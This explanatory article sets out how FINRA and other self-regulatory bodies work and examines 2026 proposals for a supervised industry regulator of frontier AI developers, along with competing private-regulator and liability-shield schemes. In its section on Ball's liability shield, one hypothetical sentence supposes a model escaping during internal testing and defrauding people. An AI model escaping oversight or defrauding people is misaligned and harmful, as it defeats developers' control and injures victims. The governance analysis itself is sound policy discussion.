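# Self-regulatory organizations like FINRA as a model for governing frontier AI developers

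## How FINRA and other self-regulatory organizations work

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run and paid for largely by an industry, that writes and enforces binding rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Similar bodies exist for futures trading, the reliability of the electric grid, and horse racing.

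In 2026 FINRA also became a model for regulating artificial intelligence. Google, Demis Hassabis (who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind) and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each backed a similar body for frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the idea went from a proposal in April to a plan under White House review by July. Most current arguments about the AI version depend on how FINRA itself works.

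### The parts of an SRO

According to Thomas, the key features of an SRO are mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does. As a result, the SRO's rules have the force of law for its members, and the SRO itself can punish those who break them. An organization that lacks one of these features is usually not an SRO.

| | Membership | Who pays | Force of its rules | Who stands above it |
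|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO | Compulsory for anyone in the business | Members, through fees | Binding; it can fine, suspend or expel | A supervising agency |
| Trade association | Voluntary | Members, through dues | A member can quit and carry on trading | No one |
| Voluntary standards body | Voluntary | Dues and sales of standards | Binding only where a law or contract adopts them | No one |
| Public agency | None; the law covers everyone in its scope | Taxpayers, or fees under a statute | Binding, with penalties | President, Congress and courts |

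A trade association lobbies for its members, but FINRA can put a broker out of business by expelling it. The law firm Sidley Austin's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) explains that Congress requires securities traders to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one. Companies can also set up an unsupervised industry body with a board and a rulebook. It may look like an SRO, but no agency oversees it and it has no legal power to bind anyone.

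Governments accept this arrangement because the industry knows its own business and pays for the regulation. The standing worry is capture, where a regulator serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of capture dealt with public agencies, which firms have to influence from outside. In an SRO, the firms already hold board seats and supply the money, so the safeguards have to come from board members outside the industry and from the supervising agency. Thomas points out that incumbents would also want to shape the rules on who must join to their own advantage, since those rules determine who bears the costs and who votes.

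### FINRA's origin, board and money

Securities traders made rules for one another long before the SEC existed. Millett, the judge who wrote the main 2024 opinion on FINRA's powers, traces these private regulators back centuries, to groups of traders who wanted the public to trust them. Congress brought the practice under federal law with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covered the stock exchanges, and the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers who dealt outside the exchanges also register with the SEC. One such association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939.

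The NASD began with fewer powers than its successor has. For decades brokers could legally stay out of it, at some commercial cost, and for a time the SEC regulated the holdouts directly. Congress widened the SEC's control over SRO rules in 1975 but did not make membership compulsory for nearly all brokers dealing with the public until 1983. In 2007 the NASD merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, and the combined body was named FINRA.

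Today FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 brokers, with a staff of roughly 4,000, similar in size to the SEC's. It is a private nonprofit corporation and takes no government money. Its members pay it more than a billion dollars a year, mainly through charges on their revenue, trades and registered staff. FINRA also collects fines, and its board decides separately how to spend them. FINRA (2026) reported that the board had approved the allocation of the previous year's fine money at its March meeting.

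Public governors now hold exactly half the seats on FINRA's board, down from a slight majority, which matters for anyone copying its make-up. Thomas, writing in July 2026, counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, which matches the 23-seat board that FINRA described in September 2024. FINRA's current board page lists 22 seats, with 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. The total can change again, since FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) allows 22 to 25 members, with the number of industry seats fixed at 10.

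A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO. Seven of the industry seats are divided among small, mid-size and large firms so that the largest cannot fill them all. Member firms elect these seven governors. Governors serve three-year terms, generally no more than two in a row. The chair does not have to be a public governor. Scott Curtis, chair since February 2025, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, and FINRA announced in July 2026 that member firms had reelected him as a governor.

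### The path of a rule

In October 2015 FINRA published a draft rule for brokers who suspect that someone is stealing from an elderly customer. Refusing a customer's instruction can itself be a violation, even if the instruction is an odd request to wire out their savings. The draft let the firm temporarily hold the payment while it investigated.

FINRA's staff draft rules, usually after consulting committees of people from member firms. For significant rules, FINRA first asks the public for comments and revises the text. The board must approve a proposal before FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it in the Federal Register and invites further comments. The SEC must normally approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings within 45 days of publication, though it can extend this to 90 days. Formal proceedings can delay the final decision until 240 days after publication. To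 be approved, a rule must be consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. Some changes, such as those to members' fees, take effect as soon as they are filed, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

FINRA filed the elder-exploitation rule in October 2016, and the SEC approved it in February 2017. It took effect in February 2018, twenty-eight months after the first draft, and the SEC accounted for less than four of those months. Thomas counts speed as a main advantage of SROs over agencies. An SRO can surely move faster than this, but self-regulation does not guarantee speed.

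The SEC can also change an SRO's rules without waiting for a proposal. The statute allows it to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" those rules, and the Supreme Court has read this as including the power to make an SRO adopt any rule the agency thinks necessary. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely does so. Other supervisors have less power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electric grid's SRO to propose a standard on a given subject but, according to Thomas, cannot penalize a poor response.

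### The path of a disciplinary case

Alpine Securities, a broker-dealer, went through much of FINRA's disciplinary process and then sued over it. Such cases commonly begin with a routine examination, a customer complaint or an alert from trading surveillance. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it has little need for them because members must provide documents and testimony on request and can be expelled for refusing. If the staff find what looks like a violation, they refer the case to FINRA's enforcement department. Most cases settle there, with the firm accepting a penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

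If the firm contests the charges, the department files a complaint and a hearing panel tries the case. The panel normally consists of a professional hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry. FINRA accused Alpine of misusing customers' money and securities, charging unreasonable fees, and making unauthorized trades and capital withdrawals. In March 2022 it ordered the firm to leave the industry and repay customers $2.3 million, and issued a permanent cease-and-desist order, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra ‘looks forward’ to defending enforcement authority in court*.

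Appeals go next to the National Adjudicatory Council, an internal FINRA body with both industry and outside members. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2025) lists a Rutgers law professor among the outside members starting four-year terms in January 2026. The council can uphold, reduce or increase a penalty. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which reviews the evidence afresh, and after that to a federal court of appeals.

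An appeal to the council suspends most penalties, and Alpine stayed in business during its appeal. In early 2023, FINRA alleged that the firm was violating the cease-and-desist order and opened a second, expedited proceeding to expel it. An expulsion order in an expedited proceeding took effect immediately, before the SEC had reviewed it. Alpine went to court to stop the proceeding.

### Exchanges and bar associations

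Stock exchanges are SROs under the same statute. They write rules for the firms that trade on them and the companies that list on them, and the SEC reviews those rules in much the same way. Unlike FINRA, an exchange also runs a market for profit. The New York Stock Exchange originally belonged to its members and Nasdaq to the brokers' association, but both became shareholder-owned companies in the 2000s. They earn money from trading fees, listings and market data. A heavy trader who dislikes an exchange's discipline can send orders to a competitor, and a company that dislikes its listing standards can list elsewhere. FINRA has less of this problem because its members have no other association to join. Partly for that reason, exchanges now pay FINRA to do much of their market surveillance, although they remain legally responsible for it.

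State courts supervise lawyers. In most states the supreme court treats control over the practice of law as part of its judicial power, and the state bar has only the authority the court delegates to it. About thirty states require every lawyer to join the state bar. In others, including New York and Illinois, the courts license and discipline lawyers through their own offices, and bar membership is voluntary. The court adopts the rules of professional conduct, usually by adapting a model text from the American Bar Association, itself a voluntary body, and normally has the final word on disbarment. Because the judges were once practicing members of the profession, they may have more expertise in the field they supervise than the SEC has in its own, but they are also closer to the people they supervise.

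### The private nondelegation doctrine

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate others only if a government agency has the final say. Two coal cases from the New Deal illustrate its limits. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set hours and wages for everyone else. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld Congress's replacement law, which let boards of producers propose minimum prices for a federal commission to approve, reject or change.

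Alpine argued that FINRA was on the wrong side of that line. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed on one point, holding that Alpine was likely to succeed in showing that FINRA may not expel a member before the SEC has reviewed the decision. The court said that review after the fact "will almost always be too little too late", because a brokerage that has shut for weeks or months has no business left to restore. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, stresses that this is why the judges treated expulsion differently from other sanctions.

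The ruling is narrow. It came at the preliminary stage, concerned only expedited expulsions, and let the proceeding against Alpine continue as long as any expulsion waited for SEC review. The majority suggested in a footnote that barring an individual might be different, since a barred broker can find other work during an appeal. It also left open whether the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the government to appoint FINRA's hearing officers. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the proceeding altogether; Sidley reports that he thought FINRA's general approach to investigation and enforcement violated the doctrine. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on June 2, 2025, according to the docket for *No. 24-904* (2025).

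That same month the Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, about a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a fund for affordable phone and internet service. The company projects how much money the fund needs, and the commission uses the projections to set what telecom carriers pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can review everything it does, and makes the decisions itself, while the company makes no policy. The ruling confirmed the old test but didn't settle much about FINRA, which plainly does more than make financial projections.

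Self-regulation is undergoing a harder test in horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The drafters modeled the law on the Maloney Act but did not give the FTC power to change the rules. When horsemen objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no authority to question the private body's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the scheme down in November 2022, and Congress quickly added the missing power in language borrowed from the securities statute. All three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking scheme have accepted it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

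The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the horseracing safety law for a second time on December 17, 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes its chief judge as finding that the racing body "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement". On this view, the FTC can use its rulemaking power to control how the racing body investigates and punishes. The Fifth Circuit rejected that view on June 11, 2026. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, reasoned that an agency cannot rewrite by rule a division of labor that Congress put in the statute. He also found it insufficient that the FTC could reverse a sanction at the end, because by then private investigators have already searched a barn, brought charges and imposed a fine. Penalties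 apply during the appeal unless someone orders a stay, and an owner who settles may never reach the FTC. Duncan compared the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns pull over and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later.

That reasoning alone would also threaten FINRA, which investigates and fines brokers without asking the SEC first. Duncan avoided that result by pointing out that the SEC can investigate and sue brokers itself, take over the enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's governors for cause and, as a last resort, revoke its registration. The FTC has none of these powers over the racing body. The opinion expressly takes no position on whether FINRA is constitutional, and Duncan noted that the older decisions upholding the brokers' SRO dealt with its rules and never squarely addressed its enforcement power.

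For now, the racing law survives in most of the country. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, and the Eighth Circuit, which had sided with the Sixth in 2024, had not ruled again as of July 2026. In *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026), Oklahoma and other states have asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's response is dated August 28, 2026, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026).

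The question the Alpine majority left open is also back in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, has filed a brief arguing that FINRA's staff enforce federal law and so must hold a proper government appointment. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), by a lawyer at the foundation, concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional. No appeals court has reached that conclusion, though Judge Walker came close in his partial dissent. He found FINRA's hearing officers nearly identical to the SEC's own administrative judges, who do need such an appointment.

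## The case for one supervised industry body

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made the case for an AI version of FINRA. He argues that a developer that spends longer on safety testing releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for the next one. Anthropic dropped a safety commitment on new releases, saying it made little sense to hold back alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Thomas says OpenAI cut its testing time under the same pressure. Developers that agree among themselves to slow down risk an antitrust suit, but if every frontier developer has to obey the same rules, caution no longer puts a developer at a disadvantage.

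He adds that the rules must apply before release, because no court can undo or compensate for a catastrophe. These arguments would also justify an ordinary government agency. The case for a private body depends on who has the knowledge, how fast the rules must change and whom the president can fire.

### Expertise, speed and independence

The people who know most about a model's dangers usually work for the company that built it, and much of what they know is secret or unwritten. Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year, far above any federal salary. An SRO funded by industry could match that pay and borrow company staff to help draft rules. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) makes the same point about pay and adds that the staff could hold security clearances.

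Thomas also expects members to want the SRO to police their rivals, because any given rule burdens some developers more than others, so some company always gains when it is enforced. That is plausible for a single rule, but over many rules a dozen companies might find it more comfortable to go easy on one another, which is the familiar worry about capture. As a further safeguard, Thomas's statute would require the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervising agency could punish it for failing to do so or bring cases itself.

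Under Thomas's April design, major rules go through agency review and public comment within months, while small changes, such as an updated test benchmark, take effect immediately unless the agency suspends them. FINRA changes its fees this way, but a benchmark can determine which models reach the market, so changing one matters more than changing a fee. By July, Thomas wrote that the private nondelegation doctrine requires the supervising agency to approve all new rules. This leaves less room for a fast track. He also proposes putting pressure on the SRO by letting the agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response is inadequate.

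The argument about independence is newer. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case over the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that independence must now come from the SRO's private board, which the president cannot dismiss. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years. A new one would need majority support from both groups, and only the board could remove a member. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

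This insulation is only partial, because the president would still control the supervising agency, which in Thomas's design could veto board candidates, edit rules and reject the budget. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to the SRO's listed subjects and require public comment, stated reasons and court review. A White House could still try to pressure a developer, but it would have to do so openly. No such requirements applied in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Thomas thinks the likely alternative to an SRO is more of this improvisation.

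Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same advantages by letting it hire outside the civil-service pay scale, charge the industry, skip ordinary rulemaking procedure and seat company experts on its technical committees. He replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination but has repeatedly given it to SROs. That argument rests on past practice, and an AI SRO would need a new statute too. Bank regulation is also a partial counterexample, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees from banks and sets its own pay, though its salaries don't reach a million dollars. After *Slaughter*, however, Congress would struggle to give an agency leaders whom the president cannot fire. Independence is therefore the strongest part of Thomas's case, provided the courts uphold the private board.

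### The designs of 2026

In April, Thomas wanted Congress to build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI, and to give each member a board seat. In July he proposed that the developers elect a limited number of governors instead. In a June paper, Google called its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Hassabis proposed a "Standards Body" in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and won praise from both Sam Altman and Musk, who are usually bitter rivals.

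The plan linked to Treasury Secretary Bessent has no public text. Outsiders know about it only from anonymous sources in a Bloomberg story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

| Design | Who must take part | Supervising agency | Who pays | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Companies above set levels of computing, revenue or research spending | A new agency | Developers, through fees | Yes |
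| Google, June | Developers of frontier models, at first those trained with 10^26 operations | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | Industry | Not at first; developers attest that they followed their own safety frameworks |
| Thomas, July | Developers with a model trained with 10^26 operations or more | A body built from CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Compute providers, through a levy | Yes, and internal use too |
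| Hassabis, July | Developers whose models reach set scores on capability tests | Federal, but he names no agency | Mostly industry | Not in the voluntary phase; afterwards yes |
| Bessent-linked plan, July | Unclear | SEC | Unclear | Unclear |

CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Thomas would separate its testing work from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not regulate. He writes that the SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising SROs but lacks the technical staff and clearances to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

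The designs differ most over release. Google's FARO would begin mainly as an audit system. Each developer would publish a safety framework, hire auditors every year to check that it followed the framework, and vouch for its compliance before releasing a materially new model. The company could fix problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. A company whose framework promised little could pass the audit by following it. Tests of the models would come later, once standards existed. In Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) describes the audits as voluntary, even though Google cites binding regulators as its models.

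Hassabis proposes that developers first share models voluntarily for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. He expects the mandatory phase to follow quickly but does not say who would decide when the tests are ready. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts his plan with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency able to block releases from the first day.

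Hassabis would also let the body set the scores that define a frontier model. Thomas would instead give the supervising agency control of the threshold, so that members cannot decide which competitors have to join.

### A model that fails its test

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times Thomas's threshold. The company must then belong to the SRO. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days. Thomas accepts that operations measure the scale of training and not the danger, and wants the supervising agency to switch to a test of capability eventually.

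Before release, the model scores above the danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge. The rules then require further safety tests, and the SRO's staff find the results inadequate. The company may not release the model or use it internally until it has reduced the risk.

The company contests the finding. It might argue that the staff tested the model without the filters that customers would face. The company and the SRO then negotiate, with the aim of fixing the model instead of punishing the company. Thomas expects nearly all disputes to end at this stage, perhaps with extra tests or closer monitoring. If the talks fail, the SRO holds a formal hearing. The company can appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

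If the company releases the model anyway, the agency can suspend the model and impose a heavy fine. Thomas also suggests that the SRO license the company's safety officers, who sign off on such tests. Their careers would then depend partly on reporting the results truthfully.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Equal rules help less if foreign rivals can ignore them. When the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, criticized America for "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, and would put open-source representatives on the board.

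In Thomas's account, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or hold board seats, because their staff could not get the clearances that sensitive tests require and Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market. The law would reach them through American cloud hosts and resellers, which could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the US version.

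Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run or alter them. A foreign developer that has already given its model away has little reason to seek approval. Thomas puts the burden on the American companies that deploy such models. The supervising agency, not the SRO, would write the rules for open-weight models, so that companies selling closed models could not write the rules for their free competitors. The agency would also keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. A company could deploy an open-weight model only if it was registered, and would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards.

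Thomas admits that a determined individual will get a foreign model regardless, but says businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That is less reassuring for the catastrophic risks the SRO is meant to address. Someone planning a cyberattack can download the weights and, with enough hardware, run them without a cloud contract. The scheme would protect American developers from unregulated competition at home better than it would protect the public from misuse.

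In the long run, Google wants other governments to accept models that the FARO has verified. Thomas likes this reciprocity, with each country testing its own developers' models. It would help with Chinese models only if China joined and the US government trusted China's tests.

### The constitutional objections

Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, says his appointments objection to FINRA also applies to any AI body modeled on it. He adds that the president must be able to remove anyone who enforces federal law. Closer supervision would not fix either problem. Morgan also complains that FINRA denies the people it regulates the full protections of the Bill of Rights.

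Thomas replies to the last point that Congress could write protections like those of the Fifth Amendment into the statute. But his design makes the appointments problem worse, because he values a board that chooses its own members and that no official can remove, which is what Morgan objects to. Such a board could also be harder to defend under the nondelegation doctrine. One reason Judge Duncan gave for distinguishing FINRA from the horseracing body was that the SEC can remove FINRA's governors for cause, a power Thomas would deny the AI supervisor.

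Congress could restore it with little loss of independence if the permitted causes were narrow. It could go further and have the agency appoint the board, as the SEC does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, another of Google's models. That would partly answer Morgan's objection, but it would put the board under an agency that the president controls.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, doubts that a lawful industry body would stay fast. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, he recalls that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep a shotgun behind the door and hoped never to use it. After Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, Frazier writes, the agency supervised self-regulators closely. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions of dollars off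 the market would attract the same scrutiny. Each added approval and appeal would reduce the speed that justified a private body.

Frazier grants much of the case for delegation. The abstract of his longer paper, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), adds the argument that other countries may accept an independent body's tests more readily than the US government's. But he would split the work among several smaller bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define the frontier and set minimum tests. The private bodies could write standards, test and audit, but a government agency would either make any decision to punish a company or stop a release,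 or review it promptly before it took effect.

Frazier also addresses what should happen to a blocked model during an appeal, a question Thomas leaves open. Releasing it would defeat the purpose of the test. But if rivals overtake the model within months, winning the appeal may be worth little. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about expelled brokers in *Alpine*. A large developer could survive on its other products, but a startup with one model might not. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review and a rule, set in advance, on whether the model may be released under temporary safeguards. Under his scheme, however, a general-purpose model would have to satisfy several bodies at once, and he admits that companies might shop for the most lenient one.

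The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) proposes other safeguards: a voluntary start, a membership threshold that the members do not set, and real federal review. Because a voluntary body coerces no one, it raises fewer constitutional problems, but it also cannot stop a race in which each company fears being the only careful one.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree with rivals on when to release products risk an antitrust case, and official status does not always protect them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state licensing board made up mostly of practicing dentists had sent dozens of letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active competitors shares the state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

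That decision concerned state boards, whereas a federal SRO would seek protection under federal law. Competitors who regulate their own market are suspect in either case. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article from George Washington University Law School, treats antitrust as the central legal limit on private AI governance. A shared safety test is fairly easy to defend, but Hassabis's suggestion that the body might coordinate a slowdown among developers would be much harder to defend without a statute, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

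Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Participants would draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could refuse to buy from companies that ignored them.

### What exists so far

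Hassabis wanted his proposed watchdog running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). As of early December, none of the proposed SROs exists. A June executive order lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that developers can decline. The order lacks an SRO's compulsory membership and binding rules.

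Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted an industry body under federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. They now plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain unclear.

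Like FINRA, the Authority would be an industry-run body that writes common standards. But it would lack compulsory membership, legal force and a supervising agency, all of which Thomas also found missing from the Frontier Model Forum. No statute would shield it from antitrust law.

The government took a different route on September 29, when Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls and monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

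On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

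The accord covers more companies than the planned Authority and involves the government directly. But it creates no common rulebook, and each company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, once ran the SEC, which supervises FINRA, but the accord gives his task force no comparable power to approve rules, hear appeals or punish a company. The two efforts could still complement each other, since the Authority plans to certify auditors and the accord's signatories have promised to hire them. Even then, neither could legally stop a company from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

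## The case for competing private regulators

An SRO is the only rule-maker for its industry, and its members help run it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a regulatory market instead. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of several licensed private regulators, which would compete for their business. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version that would protect participating companies from some lawsuits.

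### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield first set out the scheme in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government begins by choosing the outcomes it wants. For banks, it might set a minimum level of consumer access to credit. For self-driving cars, it might set a limit on accidents or a broader principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.

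The government then licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits. Every company in the field must hire one but can switch to another. Each private regulator turns the outcomes the government requires into technical requirements, checks whether its clients meet them and penalizes those that don't. The government audits the private regulators' results and can take away the license of one that performs badly.

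Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to produce better methods because a regulator can profit from inventing them. Suppose one regulator spends eight weeks having experts attack a model's safeguards, and a rival learns to get the same protection in a week with AI agents. Developers would move to the rival, and the first regulator would have to catch up. FINRA's members can't switch to another regulator, so a slow procedure costs FINRA no revenue.

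The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules individually before they take effect. In a regulatory market, the government lets private regulators choose their own methods and judges the regulators by their results. Companies have no seats on a private regulator's board, but they can switch to a competing regulator and pay their fees to it instead, as traders can with stock exchanges.

The compulsory version could conflict with the private nondelegation doctrine, since private regulators would set and enforce requirements that no agency had approved. Ball's voluntary version largely avoids that problem.

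### Ball's liability shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. A developer can apply to one of these bodies for certification, and the body audits the developer once a year against the safety and security standards it publishes. Ball would regulate the company rather than each model because developers now update their models almost weekly.

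In return, the developer gets protection from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm one wrongfully causes) when other people misuse its model. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as one that escaped during internal testing and began defrauding people.

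A developer loses the shield if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws protection because the developer broke the standards. If the commission revokes the private body's license, for example for ignoring violations, all of that body's clients lose protection at once, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball means this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

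Ball prefers competing private regulators to a single government agency partly because an agency would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies one place to lobby against AI products that compete with them. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good agency. He notes that the office that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but still lacks money and uses outdated computer systems.

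Ball opposes relying on lawsuits because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. Plaintiffs would also have reason to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. He points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and he thinks AI developers need similar protection because their technology has even more uses.

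The phone company is an awkward comparison, however. Ball acknowledges that many industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Their regulation is compulsory, while under his scheme a developer chooses whether to be regulated and by whom.

The shield would also leave some victims without compensation, because fraudsters are often hard to find or have no money. Ball replies that only about half of what courts award in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays victims from a dedicated fund, which Ball's scheme lacks.

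A liability shield can also weaken the incentive to do more than the standards require. Suppose a new safeguard would cost $5 million and prevent an expected $20 million in harm from misuse. A developer liable for that harm would save money by installing it, but a shielded developer would save money by leaving it out, unless its private regulator required it or a court would call the omission grossly negligent. Ball expects private regulators to update their standards quickly and developers to value certification for their reputation with business customers. Whether developers add such safeguards would therefore depend mostly on the quality of the private regulator.

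Ball suggests weaker versions of the liability shield. It could cover only harm below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or it could become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. He accepts that the presumption might keep some developers from joining. The value of any shield also depends on how far courts would hold developers responsible for misuse without it, which is largely unsettled.

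### Bills for independent verification organizations

The bills based on these ideas call the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, originally offered companies some legal protection, but it stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

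Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on September 9, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. No company has to hire an IVO, and the law contains no liability shield. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the recognized standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a related law creates a state registry of AI auditors. California will therefore officially recognize assessors, but they will have no power over the companies that hire them.

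Ohio's bill is closer to Ball's proposal. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, the attorney general would license IVOs, and a developer with a verified model would be presumed not liable for the risks that the IVO had checked. To overcome that presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer's misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding a newly discovered risk from the IVO, had caused the injury. An IVO could change its requirements immediately, and the attorney general would have six months to reject the change.

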